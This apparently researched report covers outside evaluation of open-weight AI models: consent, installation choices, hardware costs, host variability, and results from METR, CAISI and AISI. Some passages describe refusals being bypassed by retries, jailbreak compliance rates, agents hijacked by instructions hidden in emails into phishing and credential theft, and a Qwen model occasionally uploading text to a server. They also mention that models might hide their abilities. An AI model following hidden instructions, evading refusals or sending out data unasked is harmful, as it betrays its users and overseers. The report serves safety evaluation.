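# Third-party evaluation of open-weight AI models without the developer's agreement, and the case for asking anyway

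## Open weights, outside evaluators and the meaning of consent

A large AI model is stored as a set of files, made up mostly of weights, the numbers the model learned in training. The weights and the model's code are all anyone needs to run it. An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download. Third-party evaluation is the testing of a model by an organization that neither developed it nor belongs to its developer. Evaluators usually want to find out whether the model could help with something like a cyberattack, how readily it refuses requests, and whether it does things nobody asked for.

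To test a model on its developer's servers, an evaluator needs the developer to grant access. Published weights can be tested without that access, and government institutes and non-profit groups now regularly test open-weight models without any arrangement with the companies that made them. Evaluators still ask developers to agree to testing before release. The value of that agreement, when the files will be public anyway, depends on what a download contains and what "agreement" means.

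### What a download contains

Companies and journalists often call these models "open source", which in ordinary software means that anyone may read and change the source code. People's Daily Online, in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), explains that for AI models the phrase refers mainly to open weights. The developer may keep the training data and code private. The files can be very large. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

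Someone who uses a model through the developer's website or API (the interface other software uses to send requests to the model) sends text to the developer's computers. The developer can log the requests, close the account, or change the model at any time. Someone who downloads the weights runs the model on machines they choose. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, lists the advantages of this in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026): no data goes back to the provider, the user pays only for computing, and the provider cannot alter or retire the copy. A fixed copy is especially useful to testers because a critic who doubts a result can rerun the test on the same files.

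The same fixity also limits the safeguards. Model-level safeguards are refusals and other protections that the developer trains into the weights. System-level safeguards are the filters, monitoring and account controls that a host runs around the model. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers layering protections across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that a single failure does not defeat them all. A download includes only the model-level safeguards. Another host can build its own filters, but the next user doesn't have to. AISI also points out that people who hold the weights can often reverse refusal training easily.

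Developers also tend to use staged releases, in which they offer a model through their own service first and publish the weights later. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced in October 2026 that a successor to Kimi K3 was available on the company's service, with the weights to follow by 4 November. In August 2026, Z.ai, another Chinese developer, held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments in the meantime. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) also reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were out. So outsiders can often test a model for a short period while the developer can still withhold the weights.

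### Who does the testing

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests American and foreign models for abilities that bear on national security. It began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, and a presidential order has since changed its name from CAISI to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* covers the order. The center published its 2026 assessments of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 under the name CAISI.

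AISI is the British counterpart and has tracked the cyber capabilities of leading models since 2023. METR is a non-profit that measures how much models can do on their own. Artificial Analysis is a commercial testing firm whose Intelligence Index ranks models from many developers. It often works fast. Its first evaluation of Kimi K3, described in The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*, appeared before Moonshot had published the weights.

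Besides these four, Concordia AI runs a platform that monitors models from 15 developers for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* describes it as the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks. Competitors also test each other's models. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) examined Z.ai's model on behalf of Anthropic, which sells a rival product. This literally counts as third-party evaluation, but readers will want to compare it with an assessment from a body that has no product to sell, such as the one CAISI had published twelve days earlier.

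An evaluator needs more than outsider status to be independent. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, require that evaluators can use their own judgement and publish without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the infrastructure. Evaluators must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to sustain the work over time. Their example is Kenya's AI Safety Institute, which built tasks and annotated data in Kiswahili in a 2025 joint exercise, though no record shows it running a model. Downloading the weights meets part of these requirements, because the developer cannot take the copy back, but the evaluator still has to find the computing power.

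### METR's two labels

METR marks every entry in its public list of model evaluation reports either "Partnership" or "No company involvement". In November 2026 the list held 15 reports, 12 of them partnerships. All the reports without company involvement date from 2025, when the two kinds came out almost in alternation:

| Date in 2025 | Models tested | METR's label |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 | Partnership |
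| 12 February | DeepSeek-V3 | No company involvement |
| 27 February | GPT-4.5 | Partnership |
| 5 March | DeepSeek-R1 | No company involvement |
| 4 April | Claude 3.7 | Partnership |
| 16 April | OpenAI o3 and o4-mini | Partnership |
| 27 June | DeepSeek and Qwen | No company involvement |
| 7 August | GPT-5 | Partnership |
| 19 November | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Partnership |

Every partnership report on the list concerns closed models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The three others concern open-weight models from two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen family. It is therefore hard to isolate the effect of partnership on the results, since the partnered models also differ from the others in origin and openness.

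The labels are also coarse. "Partnership" covers both an early exercise on GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 and a report on Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, so readers can't tell from the label alone how much access METR had. METR accepts no payment for this work, though companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free usage. Adan and colleagues would count that as only partial control over the evaluator's infrastructure, since a provider can withdraw its credits.

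### Three things that "consent" can mean

A public licence gives permission to everyone who accepts its terms. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 permits use, modification and distribution, TechInformed reports, and an evaluator can use the model under it without the company ever knowing.

Each testing agreement is between one evaluator and one developer. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first American agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after public release. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* dates these agreements to August 2024 and adds that CAISI has since renegotiated them. CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations,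 including some of unreleased models.

Active help is anything the developer does beyond agreeing to be evaluated. The clearest example in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the announcement of the May 2026 agreements, is that developers frequently hand over versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. An agreement makes such help likely but doesn't guarantee it, since a company could sign and still offer only its ordinary paid service. Developers could also help without an agreement, for example by answering an evaluator's email about the right settings.

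This section covers testing that the licence permits, but that is done without a testing agreement or active help from the developer. METR calls this "no company involvement", which is slightly too strong if taken literally, because the developer has usually published more than the weights. For instance, Moonshot's repository for Kimi K3 recommends particular software for running the model. An evaluator may use all of this published material, like any other member of the public.

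The lack of an agreement should not be read as a refusal, because the developer may have ignored a request or never received one. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026 and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) four days before the date by which Moonshot had promised to release the weights. The institutes do not state whether they asked Moonshot or whether it agreed, but they do mention that the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a selective set of cyber tests.

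These distinctions matter in practice in late 2026 because the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed models, and most of the leading open-weight ones are Chinese. AISI chose the open-weight models GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, and V4-Pro, from DeepSeek, for its July 2026 comparison because they might lead in cyber capability, and it named Kimi K3 as the next to test. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reports that Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November and that Artificial Analysis ranked it highest among open-weight models on its cybersecurity benchmarks.

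CAISI has announced agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but none with Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba. None of METR's partnership reports covers a model from those four developers either. An unannounced arrangement is possible, but CAISI's mandate allows for testing without one. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists voluntary agreements with private developers and the assessment of "adversary" systems as separate tasks.

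### Capability, safeguards and behaviour

A capability test measures the best a model can do. A safeguard test measures how well the model's protections hold when a user asks for something harmful. A behaviour test looks for conduct that nobody requested, such as a hidden response to a trigger phrase. A single run can produce evidence about capability, safeguards and behaviour at once, so people confuse the three kinds of test.

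The joint assessment of Kimi K3 treats capability and safeguards separately. To measure maximal ability, UK AISI and CAISI ran the American closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off, which they note are on in the public versions. Their comparison therefore ranks the models by ability rather than by what a member of the public could get from them. They also report that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits (working attacks on software flaws).

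Without that precaution, refusals can hide ability. The non-profit SaferAI gave offensive-cyber tasks to GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, while Claude refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the benchmark, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude's refusals are strong evidence about its safeguards but provide almost no information about its hacking skill.

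Behaviour is harder to test because the evaluator may not know what to look for, and it may be very rare. Cohere Labs, an AI research group, found that a Qwen model running offline occasionally tried to upload a line of text to an Alibaba server. Colville gives the rate as less than one in 100,000 tasks. At that rate, an evaluator who ran 10,000 tasks would have less than a one-in-ten chance of seeing it. Such behaviour is also hard to interpret. Other firms reproduced it, and one of them, Zenity Labs, could find no clear trigger that would suggest a deliberate backdoor. They judged an accident of training more likely, without ruling a backdoor out.

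### Elicitation, and why weak tests read low

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, through better prompts, tools, settings or further training. It matters because capability tests mostly err by underestimating what a model can do. A model that completes a task fairly, without having seen the answer, can do the task, but one that fails under one set of conditions might still succeed with a more patient evaluator. A capability score is therefore closer to a lower bound on the model's ability than to an estimate of its maximum.

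One test of Kimi K3 was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten attempts the model reached step 17 on average, but in one attempt it completed the whole attack. If its true success rate is one in ten, an evaluator would miss this ability 90% of the time with a single attempt, and about 35% of the time with ten attempts (0.9^10).

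Evaluators have to plan for more than the number of attempts. In its July comparison, AISI allowed five attempts at each of 70 short cyber tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. It then raised the limit to 50 million on a larger set of tasks and found that each open-weight model still matched the same closed models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, AISI got past the refusal by trying again a few times. Scoring those refusals as failures would have made the model look weaker. AISI did no elicitation specific to the open-weight models, and concludes that its setup probably underestimates them slightly.

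Underestimating a model's abilities does more harm when its weights are public. After the evaluation ends, users can keep improving their prompts and tools and can train the model further, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Users may be able to draw out some of the missed ability without further training. AISI cautions that when a model stalls partway through a simulated attack, evaluators cannot tell from the record of its steps whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long task. A better scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and act in steps, might fix the second problem without changing the weights.

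## How an evaluator obtains and runs a released model

An evaluator can underestimate a model by installing it badly. A developer that hosts its model makes many choices for the user, such as how precisely to store the weights and how to turn the model's output into commands. Someone who downloads the weights has to make these choices alone. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) sets out each of these choices in an appendix and shows how much a well-funded evaluator can do with public files.

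### Downloading the weights and choosing a precision

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers share model files, and ran them on its own cloud servers. It sent no requests to Z.ai's API or to any other company that hosts the model, so it did not have to send Z.ai its unpublished tests. Epoch AI is a research group that runs many benchmarks, and its *Why benchmarking is hard* gives data security as a reason evaluators with private tests may avoid a developer's service.

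Downloading a model is slow but simple. Kimi K3's files total 1.56 TB, as the programmer Willison noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) on the day Moonshot released them. They take about three and a half hours to download at one gigabit per second.

The evaluator then chooses a precision, the number of bits used to store each weight. The full version of GLM-5.2 uses 16 bits (a format called FP16), and an FP8 version uses eight. Lowering the precision, called quantisation, saves memory but sometimes reduces performance. CAISI picked FP8 because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own users. It inferred this from a listing on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts. CAISI couldn't be certain of this without confirmation from Z.ai, but it could and did test whether FP8 had damaged the model.

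An evaluator that wants to know what customers get should run the model at the same precision as the developer's service, while one that wants to know the most the model can do should prefer the full-precision version if it can afford the hardware. There is less to decide with Kimi K3, because it ships natively in a 4-bit format, according to *Kimi K3 W4AFP8*, the description of a modified copy on Hugging Face. At half a byte each, its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 TB. The rest of the download is presumably scaling factors and the parts of the model that Moonshot kept at higher precision. The modified copy uses a different 4-bit format for most of the weights and scored within two standard errors of the original on all four benchmarks, so a careful conversion need not reduce performance much.

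### How many chips the model needs, and what they cost

GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the leading open weights model on the Intelligence Index v4.1*. The model uses only 40 billion of them for any one token, but the selection changes from token to token, so all 744 billion have to sit in the chips' fast memory. The Nvidia H200, a common AI chip, has 141 GB of it. The smallest number of chips that can hold the weights is

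chips = parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ memory per chip, rounded up.

For GLM-5.2 at one byte per parameter, that is 744 ÷ 141 = 5.3, so six chips.

| Model and precision | Size of the weights | H200s for the weights alone | Servers with eight H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, FP8 | 744 GB | 6 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2, FP16 | 1,488 GB | 11 | 2 |
| Kimi K3, native 4-bit | 1,560 GB | 12 | 2 |

The model page for *GLM-5.2-FP8* counts 753 billion parameters instead of 744 billion, which still gives six chips.

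Real deployments need more than the minimum because a model also keeps intermediate results for every token in the conversation, so that it does not have to compute them again. This KV cache grows with the length of each conversation and the number of conversations running at once. GLM-5.2 accepts up to a million tokens, and agents working on long tasks can use a good part of that. Six H200s would leave about 100 GB for the cache and everything else. Providers also usually rent these chips in servers of eight, which have 1,128 GB in total and leave 384 GB after GLM-5.2's weights. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* describes a similar installation of the FP8 version on eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. CAISI used H200s, B200s and the still newer B300s, but does not say how many.

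Amazon's cloud division charges $47.76 an hour for eight H200s in many regions, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*. Running GLM-5.2 for a week therefore costs about $8,000, and running Kimi K3 on two servers costs about $16,000. CoreWeave's *Instance Pricing* lists an equivalent server at $50.44 an hour. *NVIDIA H200 rental price per hour* (2026), a price comparison, found single chips for as little as $3.44 an hour in June. Eight at that price would cost about $4,600 a week, if the evaluator can get all eight in one machine.

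Those sums cover one running copy of the model. An evaluator that wants to run hundreds of attempts side by side may need several copies, and it also pays for the hours it spends fixing a faulty installation. Prices have risen too. ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices* reported an earlier rise for the same Amazon server, from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour, and the current price is 38% above the old one. Customers book these servers up to eight weeks ahead and pay in advance. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares renting a cluster of the chips to buying drugs, and even evaluators with enough money can't always get them.

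### Settings, prompts and scaffold

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 with the settings that Z.ai recommends. These settings include the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and top_p, which excludes the least likely tokens. They also cover the system prompt, the maximum length of a reply, the amount of reasoning, and whether the model keeps its reasoning from earlier steps.

Mistakes in running a released model are common. Moonshot AI recounts in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that users kept reporting odd benchmark scores for its model K2 Thinking, and that it traced a significant portion of them to wrong sampling settings. The company then made its own API enforce a temperature of 1.0 and a top_p of 0.95 whenever the model was reasoning, but nothing enforces these settings when an evaluator runs the downloaded weights.

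Prompts can matter as much. For its maths benchmarks, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had published with the model, which asks for an explanation, an exact final answer and a confidence score, in that order. Without it, GLM-5.2's maths scores were 5 to 10% lower. Nothing in the prompt helps with the mathematics, so an evaluator who overlooked it could easily have mistaken the lower scores for the model's real level. Epoch AI found no clear effect when it varied the prompt and temperature for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on a set of science questions. Scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the set was too small to distinguish this from chance.

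For tasks that take many steps, the evaluator adds a scaffold. CAISI used the ReAct agent in Inspect, AISI's testing software. In a ReAct loop, the model reasons about what to do, calls a tool, reads the result and starts again. CAISI also set a token budget for each task. An agent's software typically resends the whole conversation to the model at every step, so a plain count would mostly measure repetition. CAISI therefore counted output tokens in full, new input at 23% and total input at 2%. For hacking challenges and translating programs between languages, it set a budget of one million weighted tokens, enough for a million tokens of output or 50 million tokens of resent conversation.

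Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI's own scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators', and it suspects its prompt, scaffold and token budget are the cause. This matters little when CAISI ranks models against each other under the same conditions, but more when someone reads a CAISI score as the most a model can do. Tuning the scaffold to each model would bring the score closer to that maximum, but Epoch AI warns that this makes models harder to compare and can fit the scaffold to the test.

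### Checking the installation

CAISI next checked whether its copy worked as Z.ai intended. It reran two tests for which Z.ai had published scores: GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and AIME 2026, a high-school mathematics competition. It reproduced both results, which makes a gross configuration error or a large performance loss from FP8 unlikely.

The check would miss smaller faults. The standard error of CAISI's GPQA-Diamond score is two percentage points, so a loss of that size could be mistaken for chance variation. The benchmark's science questions also don't test whether the model's tool calls work.

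The check also relies on the developer's figures, so if the developer inflated them, a sound installation would look faulty. This seems to be rare for GPQA. Epoch AI compared developers' published scores with its own runs for models released from 2023 to 2025, and most agreed closely. An honest score can also be too high if the model was trained on the questions. METR tested DeepSeek-V3 for this using the original GPQA-Diamond questions, a paraphrased set, and 18 questions that the test's creators had never made public. The model did about as well on the paraphrases as on the originals and somewhat better on the unpublished questions, so memorisation probably did not explain its score.

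Moonshot has published a more demanding check for its own models. It first confirms that the host enforces the right settings, then tests image input, long answers and tool calls. The long answers are there to expose cache bugs and quantisation damage that short tests miss. The whole sequence, including a coding test that Moonshot has not released, took about 15 hours on two eight-chip servers. EvalScope, a testing toolkit, includes a version of the tool-call check. It replays 2,000 prompts and compares when the model calls a tool with results recorded from Moonshot's own service. Because Moonshot has published this baseline, any evaluator can use it without an agreement with the company.

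### METR's problem with function calls

METR had less control over its test of DeepSeek-V3 in early 2025. It used a copy of the model on another company's servers and had trouble with function calling, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results*. To use a tool, a model writes a request in a fixed format, which the software around it recognises and carries out. Models learn particular formats in training, so the host has to translate between the model's format and the one the evaluator's software uses. DeepSeek had not specified how the version it hosted itself did this, so METR told the model to write its commands as text inside marked code blocks.

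Testing without DeepSeek's own function-calling API may have lowered the model's performance. METR lists the API among the things that could have improved the model's commands, but it did not run the tests both with and without it, so the size of any loss is unknown.

The scaffold had a clearer effect. METR's basic scaffold worked well for most leading models but not for DeepSeek-V3, so METR switched to a more elaborate one called Triframe, which significantly improved the model's performance. At each step the model writes a plan, then proposes three commands that follow the plan and three that ignore it. It rates each of the six commands twice, from −2 to 2, and Triframe runs the one with the highest average.

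The lack of a partnership explains only some of METR's difficulties. DeepSeek could have answered the question about formats, but METR also says it spent less time on elicitation than it had for other models. The model seemed to have had little training as an agent, and sometimes repeated the same failed action over and over.

The format problem has eased since then. Artificial Analysis' published set-up for GLM-5.2 includes two ready-made components from SGLang, a free program for running large models. One reads the model's tool calls, and the other separates its reasoning from its answers. But ready-made software can still go wrong. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a first attempt to run Moonshot's Kimi K2 on vLLM, a similar program. The tool-calling results were very different from those of Moonshot's own service, which had made 1,286 tool calls in the same test with no formatting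 errors.

### Differences between hosts

An evaluator who uses a host, as METR did, avoids most of this work, pays by the token and can often start at once. OpenRouter offered Kimi K3 from seven hosts on the day Moonshot released the weights, and most of them charged Moonshot's own price. Artificial Analysis' Japanese-language comparison lists 17 hosts for GLM-5.2, with prices that differ by a factor of up to 6.9.

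These hosts all start from the same weights but run them differently. Some quantise the weights further to save memory. Some use an outdated chat template, the pattern of markers that separates the user's text from the model's replies, so the model receives a layout it did not learn in training. Others limit the length of replies, which cuts the model off before it finishes reasoning. Willison blames the way developers release models, often with only loose instructions for a single platform and with quantisation and format conversion left to outsiders.

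A service such as OpenRouter can also use fallback routing, which sends a request to another host if the first is busy or fails. A single test may then mix several installations of the model. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the Israeli firm A Security tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on a fixed route in November 2026 because its earlier runs, through a different provider, had involved heavy fallback.

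Several groups have measured how much the choice of host matters. Epoch AI ran the same models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosts and kept everything else constant. Its charts, reproduced by The Decoder, show Z.ai's GLM-4.6 scoring around 80% on the best of 15 hosts and below 40% on the worst. Part of that gap comes from Epoch AI's scoring. It retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed, so overloaded servers lowered the scores. Epoch AI resolves such errors before publishing its regular benchmark scores, and an evaluator who did the same would probably find a smaller gap.

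Artificial Analysis (2026) went further in August, using its own installation of the official weights as a reference for comparing each host. It counts a host as equal to this reference if the difference is within the margin of error. A personal blog, ndurner's *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, collects further cases, including one in which the same small model behaved differently on two machines with different software.

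| Model | Test | Difference | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | GPQA-Diamond | About 80% on the best hosts, below 40% on the worst | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.2 | 250 hard academic questions | Hosts with the tightest output limits scored half the reference or less | Artificial Analysis |
| gpt-oss-120b | 500 tool-calling tasks | 22% on some hosts, 37% for the reference | Artificial Analysis |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tool calls, hard questions and long documents | Most hosts equal to the reference | Artificial Analysis |
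| gpt-oss-20b | Security tests | Sometimes 10 points or more between two set-ups | ndurner |

The results for DeepSeek V4 Pro show that a hosted test can work well, but it is hard to know in advance which host to trust. Epoch AI found that hosts were noticeably worse at serving new models than established models, and evaluators most want to test new models. Some faults are also hard to spot from outside. For example, gpt-oss scored the same at its low, medium and high reasoning levels on Amazon's Bedrock service because Bedrock did not receive the right reasoning setting from OpenRouter.

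Most of these faults make a model look less capable than it is, but errors in testing safeguards could go either way. CAISI cautions that tests through hosted APIs might have given different results from its own, especially for security and safeguards. If a host runs its own filters, the model will seem safer than the copy anyone can download. CAISI added no filters to the open-weight models it tested, because someone running the weights privately would have none.

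### Who can afford it

A small research group can afford hosted testing. Artificial Analysis (2026) calculated in February that running its whole Intelligence Index on GLM-5, an earlier model in the same family, cost about $547 at the median price of third-party hosts. The same amount would rent Amazon's eight-chip server for about eleven hours. But a group that uses a host has to accept the host's configuration and cannot examine the model's internal workings or train it further.

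Adan and colleagues offer a framework that helps describe what such a group lacks. It separates design authority, the power to decide what to test and how, from infrastructure authority, control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that a test needs. They applied it to twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Where African researchers designed the work but did not control the infrastructure, they were at most partly independent. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this is a documented pattern rather than a statistical result. It also follows partly from their requirement that independent evaluators be able to run and repeat the tests.

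These projects worked with far less computing power than GLM-5.2 needs. Sunbird AI in Uganda, one of only two projects rated as highly independent, used about 20 chip-hours for one of its studies, paid for by a grant. An eight-chip server would use that much in two and a half hours. Lelapa AI in South Africa had eight A100 chips through free Microsoft credits, but even eight of the larger 80 GB version could not hold GLM-5.2 at FP8. IrokoBench, a benchmark for African languages, combined computing from five short-term sources. None of the five capability-benchmarking projects documented computing power that would last beyond the project, which an evaluator needs to test each new model as it comes out.

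Money is only part of the explanation. Adan and colleagues also looked at the three joint exercises of the international network of AI safety institutes. The institutes that led each exercise ran the models, and Australia, France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office also ran some tests. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of them. Canada is a rich country, though it may have chosen not to run models. In some projects, hardware was not an obstacle. A study of AI for fetal ultrasound, led from Barcelona, needed only one consumer-grade graphics chip. Hospitals in five African countries supplied scans for it, but African institutions took no part in the design or the analysis.

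## What tests without company involvement have found

METR, CAISI and AISI usually summarise their tests of released models as a lag, the time since the best closed models first performed as well as the open-weight model does now. Their published estimates mostly fall between four and eight months. AISI treats the lag as preparation time, because defenders who can use the best closed models have roughly that long before attackers can get similar abilities without safeguards. But the lag measures past progress, so it can't show how soon an open-weight model will match today's best closed one.

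### How long a task DeepSeek's models could finish

In February 2025, METR tested whether DeepSeek-V3 could carry out cyberattacks, copy itself and keep running without help, or automate AI research. METR gave the model 83 tasks that take people five minutes to eight hours. All of the tasks are easier than the dangerous activities, so a model that fails them probably can't do those activities, but passing doesn't necessarily mean a model is dangerous.

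METR measured difficulty by paying experts to attempt most of the tasks and timing them. It then ran the model, usually five or more times per task, and fitted a curve relating its success rate to the experts' times. On this curve, DeepSeek-V3 had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes an expert about 30 minutes. That put it level with leading models from mid-2024, about six months behind the frontier. A 50% success rate may be too low for work that needs reliability, and none of the models METR compared could do tasks longer than 20 minutes with an 80% success rate.

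METR also gave V3 six AI research problems from a benchmark called RE-Bench. It split an eight-hour budget into half-hour runs and kept the best score. The model did about as well as an expert at the 24th percentile.

A month later, METR tested DeepSeek-R1, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* gives R1's even-odds task length as 35 minutes, against just under 33 for V3 on the same 76 tasks. METR had expected the reasoning to help more. In DeepSeek's own paper, R1 scored at least 30 percentage points higher than V3 on two programming benchmarks, but only seven points higher on SWE-bench Verified, which is closer to the long tasks METR uses. METR suspects R1 needed more training as an agent.

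METR estimated at that point that open-weight models were about seven months behind. On the autonomy tasks alone, R1 scored slightly above o1-preview, which OpenAI had released four months before R1. The seven-month estimate presumably also reflects R1's AI research results, which were no better than GPT-4o's.

METR found no strong evidence that either model could carry out cyberattacks or replicate itself, but it did not rule this out. Less than a week of work on the scaffold noticeably improved R1's performance on practice tasks, so more work might have improved it further. METR also didn't check whether the models could deliberately hide their abilities. In June 2025, it evaluated DeepSeek models again, along with Qwen models.

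### CAISI's reports on DeepSeek and Kimi in 2025

A former American diplomat writes in Just Security that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders were indecisive. DeepSeek could not have delayed the report.

In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model, V3.1.

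The differences in security were much larger. CAISI tested openly malicious requests with a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round refusals. R1-0528, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model, answered 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models. When used as an agent, it was also 12 times as likely to follow instructions that an attacker had hidden in material it read, such as an email. In CAISI's simulations, agents hijacked this way sent phishing emails and stole login details.

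CAISI's announcement was openly political. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI also tested how often the models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, and found that DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones. This is a good reason to look closely at how CAISI chooses its comparisons, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

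CAISI next tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025. It judged Kimi the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. The scores only partly support this. The two models tied at 40% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but Kimi scored 50.5% against V3.1's 36.7% on CVE-Bench, another hacking benchmark. Kimi also gained about seven points on each of two maths competitions, but only 1.4 points on SWE-bench Verified.

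CAISI also repeated its political questions in four languages. Kimi's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, so an evaluator who tested only in English would have missed most of the agreement.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the aggregate score

In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains and concluded that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI (2026) found a gap that varied widely from one benchmark to another:

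| Benchmark | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Public | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (translating programs) | Private | 44% | 60% | 78% |
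| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Semi-private | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CAISI's aggregate score | | 800 | 999 | 1260 |

The aggregate score comes from item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. CAISI treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimates abilities and difficulties together, from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. This lets it compare models that were not all run on the same benchmarks. It weights domains equally, and benchmarks equally within each domain.

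It then puts the abilities on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If one model scores D points more than another,

odds for the stronger model = odds for the weaker model × 10^(D/400).

If the weaker model solves a task half the time, its odds of success are 1 to 1. A model with 200 more points has odds of about 3.16 to 1, or a 76% chance, and a model with 400 more points has odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance. On a harder task that the weaker model solves 20% of the time, 200 more points raise the chance to 44%, and 400 more points raise it to 71%.

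Opus 4.6 scored 199 points more than V4 Pro, and GPT-5.5 scored 460 more. On a task that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, the formula gives Opus 4.6 about a 76% chance and GPT-5.5 about 93%. Each score averages over very different tasks, so it can't show that a model is strong in one domain and weak in another. V4 Pro, for example, beat Opus 4.6 on all three maths benchmarks.

CAISI converts points to months by finding when American models had a similar score. It considers V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. GPT-5.5 came out at about the same time as V4 Pro, so the American frontier had risen by roughly 460 points in eight months, or nearly 60 points a month. The 95% margin on V4 Pro's score is 28 points either way, or about half a month at that rate, so statistical noise is a small part of the uncertainty in the eight-month figure.

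### The dispute over eight months

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old, while CAISI's put it eight months behind the leading models. This difference doesn't imply that either side misreported a score. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond, and most of the disagreement comes from which benchmarks each side used.

CAISI built PortBench itself and has not published the tasks, so outsiders, including DeepSeek, can't rerun them or look for mistakes. CAISI keeps the tasks private so that developers cannot train on them, accidentally or deliberately. V4 Pro also trailed on ARC-AGI-2, which comes from the independent ARC Prize Foundation, and on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public, so the gap does not depend on PortBench alone.

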